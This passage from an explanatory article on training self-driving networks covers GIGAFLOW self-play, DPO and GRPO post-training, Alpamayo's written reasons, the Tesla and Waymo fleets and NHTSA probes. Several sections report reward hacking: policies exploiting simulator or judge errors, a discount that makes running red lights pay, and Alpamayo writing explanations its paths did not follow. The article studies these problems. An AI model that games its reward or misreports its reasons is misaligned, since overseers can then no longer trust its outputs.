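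Because imitation already taught ordinary driving, the reward only had to cover safety:

R = min(d − 1, 0) + clip(e − 1, −2, 0)

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative if the car has left it. The clip function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that is well away from the edge and passes 0.4 metres from a parked van receives −0.6. This graded penalty led to fewer failures than a penalty of −1 for each crash or departure from the road.

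To find difficult segments, the team trained a classifier to predict which ones would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them in simulation. All four policies in the next table trained on the most difficult 10% of the training data. The table shows the share of test segments in which each policy hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route progress, all segments |
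|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to make its whole drives resemble human ones. On the hardest 1% of segments, adding the reward led to 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. Across all segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the method with the reward, but the difference was within the variation between training runs.

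The combined policy covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers did. A slower car has more time to react and meets fewer hazards in ten seconds, so some of the policy's advantage may have come from driving slowly. In another test, a small reward for progress made the car cover much more of the route without many more failures.

Other road users in the simulator repeated their recorded movements and could not react. If the policy braked where the human driver had not, the car behind might run into it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and attributed 15 to this cause, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. The failure rates therefore include some crashes that a real driver in the car behind would have prevented.

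### GIGAFLOW

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with no human driving data. They used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, in which the same policy controls all road users, so they react to one another.

The policy received structured observations rather than video. These included the position, direction, speed and size of each of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations or driving styles. They also included nearby lane points, road edges, stop lines and traffic lights.

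The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy had about three million parameters and no memory, so it could compute millions of decisions per second. Each hour of computing produced 42 years of simulated driving. The full run took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics cards. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million km, the run would have cost less than $8,000.

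Most of this driving was uneventful, so the team, which trained with PPO, discarded every step that turned out about as expected, meaning that the absolute value of its advantage was less than 1% of the recent maximum. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. There was so much simulated traffic that even rare situations occurred often enough to learn from.

### Random drivers and vehicles

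Training against copies of one policy could be poor practice because they might all drive alike. AlphaStar's designers had kept a league of saved players to provide varied opponents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead gave each road user different rewards.

Each one earned a point for reaching a destination or waypoint and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, or accelerating harshly. The simulator chose most of the weights at random. For example, the penalty for a collision at speed v, in metres per second, was:

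α + 0.1 · v, with α drawn at random between 0 and 3

A reckless driver lost 1 point for hitting another car at 10 metres per second, while a careful one lost up to 4. Each road user received its own reward weights as input but not those of the others, so it had to learn to cope with drivers whose style it did not know. After training, engineers could choose the driving style by setting the weights.

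Vehicles were 0.8 to 7 metres long and differed in acceleration and steering response. Up to 5% of the drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned from encounters with these faulty drivers but not from their actions.

Some skills took a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they still could not merge reliably from the far lane, but after 100 billion they all got through without incident.

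### What GIGAFLOW's results show

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same policy on three benchmarks without further training. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the earlier results are the best ones the researchers list.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Hand-written driver with exact data |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Diffusion-ES, a planner that uses a learned model |
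| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | Behaviour cloning |

Waymax and nuPlan use maps and starting positions from real traffic, and GIGAFLOW had trained on neither. Its success there is good evidence that driving skills learned through self-play can transfer to unfamiliar streets. The CARLA result is weaker evidence because the training maps were stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of CARLA's own maps. The researchers designed the combined score for Waymax themselves, but GIGAFLOW's collision rate there was also lower than behaviour cloning's (0.43% against 4.59%).

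In Waymax, GIGAFLOW's path differed from the human driver's by 5.87 metres on average, compared with 2.26 metres for behaviour cloning. GIGAFLOW still crashed less, which is another reason not to judge driving by path error.

In GIGAFLOW's test, simulated cars averaged 3 million km between incidents. People in the United States drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable. All 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy with cautious settings, and the team removed the random disturbances used in training. The test also had no human drivers and no cameras that could miss a pedestrian.

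*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most successes of self-play come from zero-sum games. On the road, however, everyone benefits from avoiding a crash, and copies of one policy that drive together can settle on habits that people do not share, such as expecting the car on the left to give way at a narrow gap. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may be unable to coordinate safely with people. It therefore rewards behaviour to which a model of human driving assigns a high probability.

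GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for a policy that never moved. GIGAFLOW's driving was therefore somewhat human-like, but the test does not measure whether people would find it easy to predict.

*TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for training only on synthetic maps and with uniform vehicle dynamics. The second criticism is only partly fair, since GIGAFLOW varied acceleration and steering response, though every road user followed the same basic model of motion. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) addresses the map problem by running self-play on the map of the city where the car will drive.

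GIGAFLOW's results have also proved difficult to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes models that did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance, although the team had changed the training process in several ways and did not attempt an exact copy. The team hopes to use self-play for a car in Tartu, Estonia.

### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

A policy learns to earn its reward, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Kendall and colleagues noted that a car rewarded for the distance it drives without human intervention might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns across oncoming traffic in Britain. Their reward also did not depend on the passenger's destination.

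GIGAFLOW's discount factor, 0.999 per 0.3-second step, could make running a long red light more rewarding than waiting. Suppose a destination worth 1 point lies just beyond the light. Waiting 10 seconds reduces its value by about 3%, and waiting two minutes reduces it by about 33%. If the penalty for crossing the line is 0.2 points, the car earns more by waiting at the short light but driving through the long one.

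Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. They report that the policy also stopped at much longer lights in the benchmarks. The remedy worked because the policy had no memory and could not tell how long it had been waiting, but it also depended on the engineers noticing the problem.

Benchmark scores can also make poor rewards. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A policy trained to maximise that score could gain by driving through a red light. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle.

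Researchers disagree about how to balance several aims in one reward. GIGAFLOW trains a network on many different balances, so that one can be chosen after training. *CaRL* (2025) argues that this may require more experience, because the network has to learn many ways of driving, and instead proposes a reward with a single main component. Neither approach helps if the designers leave an important aim out of the reward.

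### Closing the loop with camera images

GIGAFLOW's speed depended on not rendering images. *CaRL* estimates that training vision networks at a similar speed might take as much computation as pretraining a large language model. But camera-based networks also need closed-loop training, so the simulator has to render what the cameras would see after each action.

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 survey by Chitta, Packer and colleagues at NVIDIA, compares training methods by who chooses the actions, how the surroundings respond, and whether the training signal comes from an expert, a reward or both. In this scheme, PilotNet's shifted images count as altered demonstrations. Letting the network choose its own actions reveals more of its mistakes but may lead it into situations unlike any in the recordings.

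One way to produce the images is to reconstruct real streets from recordings. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents a street as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from them match the recorded images, and can then draw the street from a new position. Unlike PilotNet's flat-ground method, this accounts for the distance of poles and trees, but it still has no information about surfaces that the cameras never recorded.

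RAD, a system cited in *DriveZero* (2026), used reinforcement learning in such reconstructions at large scale. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to closed-loop driving in the same kind of reconstruction. NVIDIA has published a guide to closed-loop training for its Alpamayo models.

Another source of images is a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from the current scene and the car's action. Some world models generate video. Others predict only a compact set of features, which takes less computation but gives engineers no picture to check. In either case, the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, just as PilotNet's networks once steered by distortions in their simulator.

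Chitta, Packer and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and cost in all these methods. They also find gaps between research and what companies do.

### Reward-based training after imitation

Most camera-based networks don't start reinforcement learning from scratch. They first learn by imitation, as AlphaStar did, and then go through what *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls post-training. The survey divides this stage into four families:

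- In distillation, a stronger teacher labels situations, ideally ones that the network has reached itself.
- In preference-based training, the network learns from pairs of plans in which one is better than the other.
- In reinforcement learning, each sampled plan receives a numerical reward.
- In test-time refinement, the network stays unchanged, and a separate check picks the best of several plans. DriveSafer's safety check works in this way.

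Preferences are useful when several plans are possible but one is more appropriate. Let y⁺ be the preferred plan, y⁻ the rejected one, o the observation and π₀ the policy before post-training. A common method, DPO (direct preference optimization), minimises:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | o) / π₀(y⁺ | o) ) − log( π(y⁻ | o) / π₀(y⁻ | o) ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the update. When training starts, π equals π₀, so the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better plan and halves the probability of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. One method in the survey, TakeAD, builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the network.

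For reinforcement learning, researchers have borrowed GRPO (group relative policy optimization) from work on language models. The network proposes several plans for the same scene, and each plan's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four plans score 90, 80, 80 and 0, their advantages are about 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.7. Training mainly makes the fourth plan, perhaps one that ends in a collision, less likely. If all four plans crash and score zero, the network doesn't learn from the group what to do instead. A penalty usually keeps the network close to its original policy, as in AlphaStar's training.

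The rewards often come from fixed rules about collisions, progress and comfort. Some methods use the NAVSIM score itself as the reward, which makes a later NAVSIM result weaker evidence of good driving. According to the survey, fixed rules also don't capture whether a lane change is natural or whether a car gives way at the right moment. Researchers therefore train other networks to judge these qualities, in some cases from human preferences. These networks can also make mistakes, and a policy trained against them for long enough may learn to exploit those mistakes.

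### Self-play from simple pictures

One experiment suggests that images for closed-loop training need not be realistic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that shows vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. On one graphics card, it simulates about 50,000 steps of driving per second, counting each road user's steps separately.

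Even at this speed, reinforcement learning from images would have been too expensive. The drawing was cheap, but every one of billions of steps would have required computation in a large driving network. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the training into three stages:

1. A small teacher learned by self-play from structured observations, in much the same way as GIGAFLOW's policy.
2. A camera-based student controlled every road user in Gigapixel. At each situation it reached, the teacher took over in a parallel copy of the simulation, and the student learned to predict the teacher's path. This is DAgger with many learners on the road at once.
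3. The part of the student that processes images trained on pairs of real and simulated views of the same scene. It learned to produce the features that the planning part already understood from the simple pictures, and the planning part stayed unchanged.

The third stage addresses the gap between simulated and real images without teaching the network to drive again. It cannot supply information that the boxes left out. For example, the plain boxes have no brake lights or indicators, so the planning part could not learn what they mean.

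The team used two versions of a network called DrivoR, one that outputs a single path and one that scores several. The table compares their driving scores in the HUGSIM simulator.

| Version | Source of paths | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | Human drivers | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single path | Self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
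| Several paths | Human drivers | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Several paths | Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play raised both averages even though the network never trained on a human driver's path. Nearly all of the improvement came from scenarios of medium difficulty. In extreme scenarios, both self-play versions scored lower than their counterparts, so the results do not suggest that self-play helps most in the most dangerous situations. Another version of DrivoR, which used human paths and an additional method called SimScale, averaged 38.1, almost the same as the best self-play version.

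Rowe and colleagues list a score of 32.7 for UniAD, almost the same as in Look's later tests, so the two sets of scores are probably comparable. If so, Look's best textbook planner, which scored 41.8, did better than either self-play network. HUGSIM's pictures are also reconstructions, so none of these scores measures driving on a real road with real cameras. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the scarcity of real-vehicle tests among the main difficulties in judging such methods.

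## End-to-end driving systems on public roads, 2023–2026

Researchers seldom get to test their networks on real vehicles, but several companies run driving networks on public roads every day. Most of these companies publish far less than researchers do. Tesla, for example, has released neither its network's parameters nor most of its test results, so outsiders rely on release notes, executives' talks and the behaviour of its cars.

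### Tesla's change to a learned planner

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver must supervise it at all times. For version 11, programmers wrote explicit planning rules, such as rules for roundabouts. In 2024, version 12 replaced these rules on city streets. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code.

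The change did not cover all driving at first. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that version 12 replaced the entire system from camera to controls. However, the release notes mention only city streets, and Fortune (2025) reports that highway driving used hand-written rules until the end of September 2024.

InsideEVs reported that in a demonstration before the release, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, replied that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a complete stop. A network that imitates ordinary drivers will also learn to roll through stop signs unless its engineers choose training recordings that prevent it.

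In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) gave three reasons for Tesla's switch to an end-to-end network. First, good driving involves trade-offs that are hard to write as rules. For example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle. A programmer would have to set penalties for driving through the puddle and for entering the lane, and the right balance depends on how far ahead the road is clear. Second, a perception module passes the planner only a simplified description of the scene, which can leave out important details. Third, a single network takes about the same time for every decision, while the time taken by code with many branches varies.

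### What Tesla has disclosed since

According to Elluswamy, the network receives video from seven or eight five-megapixel cameras, along with the route, the car's speed and other data on its motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Thirty seconds of this input would come to about two billion tokens, the units into which such a network divides its data, while the output is about two tokens. He said a standard transformer would struggle with so much input, but he did not explain how the car's network reduces it.

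With so many inputs, a network can easily learn misleading correlations, like the one between the brake light and braking. Tesla addresses this by choosing its training data carefully. Teslarati reports that the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and Tesla keeps only a small part of it. Small networks in the cars detect rare situations, and Tesla also compares the model's predictions with what happened. Many of these clips come from people driving, so they add rare events but few examples of recovering from the network's own mistakes.

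Engineers can also have the same model produce readable outputs, such as objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional map of occupied space, or an explanation in words. These outputs make FSD end-to-end in the broad sense, although the car needs only the steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy did not mention a separate safety check on those commands, so it is unclear whether there is one.

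Elluswamy showed a video in which a car ahead of a Tesla spun out of control, hit a barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla began braking hard before the other car reached the barrier. Elluswamy took this as a sign that the network had predicted the rebound. The network may equally have learned to brake whenever a nearby car moves strangely, and one video isn't enough to show which.

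Tesla has also trained a world model that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Engineers use it to replay old failures with a newer network, or to simulate another car cutting in. Elluswamy said it could also be used for closed-loop reinforcement learning, but did not say that Tesla had trained its released network this way.

Less is certain about the later versions of Tesla's system. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 13 processed higher-resolution video about 36 times per second, and that version 14 was about 30 times larger than version 12 and added microphones to detect sirens. They also mention unnamed reports that version 14 switches between specialised sub-networks. Futunn, a financial news site, reports that version 14 already runs a small language model for reasoning. Tesla has not published a technical paper, so outsiders cannot check these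 details.

### Waymo's research model and its fleet

Waymo has described two systems, one that drives its taxis and a research model called EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). EMMA is built on Gemini, Google's model for text and images. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it first learned from images and text and then learned to output actions. It receives video from cameras all around the car, along with a route command and the car's past positions, both written as text. It outputs a list of coordinates for the car to drive through, also as text. With a different prompt, the same model lists nearby objects or lanes.

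EMMA achieved the best path predictions on nuScenes at the time. That is weak evidence that it drives well, because EMMA, like Ego-MLP, receives the car's recent motion. Hwang and colleagues listed three obstacles to using it in a real car: it could not combine its images with lidar or radar, it needed a lot of computation, and closed-loop testing would require simulated images that also take a lot of computation to generate.

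The system in Waymo's taxis has three main parts, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025):

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It reacts quickly and outputs objects along with learned features.
- A vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be free, but this model can signal that the car should turn around.
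- A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and propose paths for the car.

Training signals pass through all three parts, so this system is also end-to-end in the broad sense. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo calls end-to-end a way of training rather than a type of architecture. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller student models to copy it.

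A separate layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. Waymo does not say how often the layer rejects a path. The cars also use detailed maps as input.

Waymo trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. In 2026 it introduced a world model that Waymo (2026) says can generate both camera and lidar data. Another model, the Critic, flags poor driving in recordings from Waymo's taxis, and Waymo then generates better actions for those moments and adds them to the training data. As in DAgger, the corrections apply to the policy's own mistakes.

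### Wayve and openpilot

Wayve, whose Renault learned to follow a lane in 2018, now trains a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task. It argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. However, Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert" sub-system, and it found no details of how that sub-system works. Wayve has written about training an emergency reflex in simulation, to which it could add sensors beyond its usual ones. Understanding AI speculates that this resembles Waymo's sensor fusion encoder.

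comma.ai has published more about openpilot, its camera-based driver-assistance system. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained its policy in two closed-loop simulators. One shifts recorded images, as PilotNet's did, and the other is a learned world model. Both produced policies that drove without any hand-coded driving rules, in simulation and in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

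A reader's comment under the Understanding AI article describes a separate processor called Panda that checks the messages openpilot sends to the car. This kind of check doesn't require understanding the network, because it only tests whether commands are within limits.

### How Alpamayo learned to give reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is the best-documented of the vision-language-action driving models. It writes a short explanation of its next action, then plans a path. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) tests a version that uses two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and the car's recent motion.

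To learn this, the model needed recordings with reasons attached. The explanations in existing datasets were often vague ("be cautious") or irrelevant ("sunny weather"). Some also referred to events that happened later in the clip. Training on those creates the same problem that *LEAD* found with teachers that knew about hidden pedestrians. NVIDIA's labelling procedure was designed to avoid this:

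1. Select clips in which the car responds to something or prepares to, such as slowing for a pedestrian.
2. Mark the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
3. List the possible causes, using only the two seconds of video before that moment.
4. Watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane change".
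5. Write a short explanation that links the decision to its causes.

The dataset has 700,000 clips. People label about a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest. To check the automatic labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. Even a good label is an interpretation of the video, because nobody recorded what the driver was thinking.

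### From reasons to a path

After writing its explanation, Alpamayo chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each of 64 moments, 0.1 seconds apart. Curvature is 1/r, the value PilotNet used for steering. A simple model of the vehicle turns these values into speeds v and headings θ:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1 · aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + 0.1 · κᵢ · vᵢ + 0.005 · κᵢ · aᵢ

If a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared and follows a curvature of 0.02 per metre, then after 0.1 seconds it has slowed to 9.8 metres per second and turned by about 1.1 degrees. Planning in terms of acceleration and curvature rules out paths that jump sideways.

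A second, smaller network produces the values by flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a realistic plan. In training, the program mixes the recorded plan p with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = t · p + (1 − t) · ε

The network takes x as input and learns to predict the direction p − ε. If the noise for one acceleration value is −0.6 and the recorded value is 0.4, the direction is 1.0. When driving, a network that predicted this direction perfectly would start at −0.6 and reach 0.4 in five steps of 0.2. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, so the network doesn't have to average a left turn and a right turn into a path between them.

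*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) confirms that the path network receives the language model's internal values for the images, the car's motion and the written explanation. The explanation can therefore influence the path, but the network could also use the images instead.

To strengthen the connection, NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward had three parts. For the first, another large model graded the explanation from 0 to 5. For the second, a program converted the path into basic actions, such as braking or steering left, and gave 1 point if both the speed and the steering matched the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The third favoured smooth paths that stayed close to the human driver's and avoided collisions.

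### What the reasoning improved

NVIDIA compared versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On difficult recorded scenes, the version that output only a path had an average error of 0.994 metres, measured on the best of six proposed paths. Writing a full explanation before the path reduced the error to 0.868 metres. Naming only the basic actions, without explaining their causes, achieved about half of that improvement, with an error of 0.928 metres.

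The closed-loop test used 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each, in a simulator that reconstructs real streets. The table shows the results before reinforcement learning, with the reported uncertainty.

| Measure | Path only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounter with another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
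| The same, without encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The 25% reduction in close encounters mentioned in NVIDIA's summary is a difference of about one scenario in 75, which is well within the uncertainty. The evidence that the car stayed on the road more often is stronger. Other road users followed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

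On a powerful graphics card, Alpamayo needed 99 milliseconds per decision, 70 of which went to writing a 40-token explanation. The version without explanations needed 29 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels about one metre during the extra time. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without interventions but did not report the distance or number of trips, so the test shows only that the system can run in a real car.

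### Whether the reasoning drives the action

The reinforcement learning experiments give the most direct evidence on this point. Consistency is the average of a score that is 1 when the path matches the explanation and 0 when it does not. Path error is measured on the most likely path.

| Training | Path error | Grade for explanation | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
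| Reward for explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanation and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same, with a safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanation, its driving model wrote better explanations but followed them less often. In one example from before this training, the model wrote that it would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the path it produced, the car stopped and stayed stopped. Rewarding consistency between the explanation and the path corrected this mismatch and reduced the path error.

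A high consistency score doesn't prove that the explanation causes the action, because the images could lead to both. Hwang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether EMMA wrote its reasons before or after the path. Reasons written afterwards cannot have guided the path, so any benefit to EMMA probably came from training on them, which may have taught the model to detect what matters.

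A stronger test would keep the images the same, change the explanation from "yield to the pedestrian" to "keep going", and check whether the path changes. De Haan and colleagues similarly hid parts of the input to find out which ones mattered. Until a model passes such a test, an engineer investigating a crash should treat its explanation as a clue to what the model responded to, and check it against the images and the path.

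### Where the systems operated in late 2026

The table compares the systems. Driverless operation (Level 4) means that a system drives within set limits and nobody is responsible for taking over.

| System | Sensors | Design | Separate check | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | Cameras; reportedly microphones | One network with optional readable outputs | Not disclosed | Driver; nobody on board in most robotaxi cities |
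| Waymo's fleet | Cameras, lidar, radar | Two encoders and a decoder, with objects and maps as readable outputs | Layer that checks every path | Nobody on board |
| EMMA | Cameras | Language model that writes paths, objects and reasons | None described | Research model |
| Wayve | Cameras, with others possible | One main network | "Safety expert", details not public | Depends on the product |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Two cameras in tests | Language model that writes reasons, plus a path network | None described for the research model | Test car |
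| openpilot | Cameras | Network trained in simulators | Separate processor | Driver |

Most people who use these networks are drivers who supervise them. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla offered supervised FSD in the United States, Canada, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand by early 2026, and they expected the Mercedes CLA, with NVIDIA's system, to follow that year. In NVIDIA's design, a conventional rule-based system runs alongside the network and takes over if the network's confidence, as estimated by a monitor, is too low.

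Wayve was preparing for driverless service by November 2026, when InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* listed it among the companies that had agreed to offer driverless vehicles through Uber's app. The agreement does not show that Wayve was already carrying passengers without a driver.

Tesla's robotaxis served five Texas cities (Austin, Houston, Dallas, San Antonio and Fort Worth) and three in Florida (Tampa, Miami and Orlando). International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) mentions a supervisor on board only in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of these cities had adapted Model Y cars. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, carried the public in Austin from September and in Dallas from 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*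 (2026). Cars with an empty driver's seat may still get human help. In Tesla's first Austin pilot, remote staff could watch the cars and possibly intervene.

Waymo operated on a larger scale than Tesla. Its cars drove in 15 US cities with nobody at the wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and it gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs. By August 2026, Waymo had driven over 200 million miles without a human driver. James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) reports that Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on 3 September.

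The two fleets were much closer in size in Texas. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars registered there for driverless operation in mid-November, although a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet.

In November, Waymo also suspended public freeway rides in every market that had them, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways over safety incidents. According to СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel and did not say how long the suspension would last.

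## What crashes and investigations show about driving networks, 2024–2026

Much of the public evidence about how commercial driving networks fail comes from official investigations. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, keeps the most detailed records. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance or driverless system was active within the 30 seconds before impact, and car owners can submit complaints.

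If these reports suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It moves to an engineering analysis once it has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. A recall may follow, which for driving software is often an over-the-air update.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

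On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD after identifying four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone, according to Axios (2024). By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD. It also began examining six more recent incidents.

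The investigation concerns Tesla's degradation detection system, software that should notice when the cameras no longer provide a usable picture and then warn the driver. Tesla developed it in 2021, when it began to rely on cameras alone instead of cameras and radar. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes three related failures:

- The software did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or detected them only immediately before the crash.
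- The driver received no warning, or one that came too late to react to.
- In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

When a network detects no vehicle, the road may be empty, or the picture may be too poor to show a vehicle that is there. The car should keep going in the first case and slow down in the second. A late warning is of little use to the driver. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a warning one second before impact comes 30 metres from the obstacle, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit it before braking.

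Warning earlier and more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are impaired in one of every 1,000 moments, and a detector catches 99% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal moments. In 100,000 moments, it gives 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings are correct. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems.

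In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to judge this trade-off, including the detector's correct and false alarms, its alert threshold, and the time between when an obstruction first appears and when the driver is warned. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime, which makes the alert less bothersome to drivers but easier to miss.

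Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented them. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

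NHTSA was also concerned that drivers might not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including chief executive Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. When Land Line checked NHTSA's page for the case, nearly all of the 55 documents were redacted or were requests for redaction, so outsiders have had little chance to follow it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), a review from October, lists no recall and no step in the case after March.

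### Red lights and oncoming lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main types of report in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Some reports alleged more than one violation, so the rows overlap.

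| Behaviour | Owners' complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
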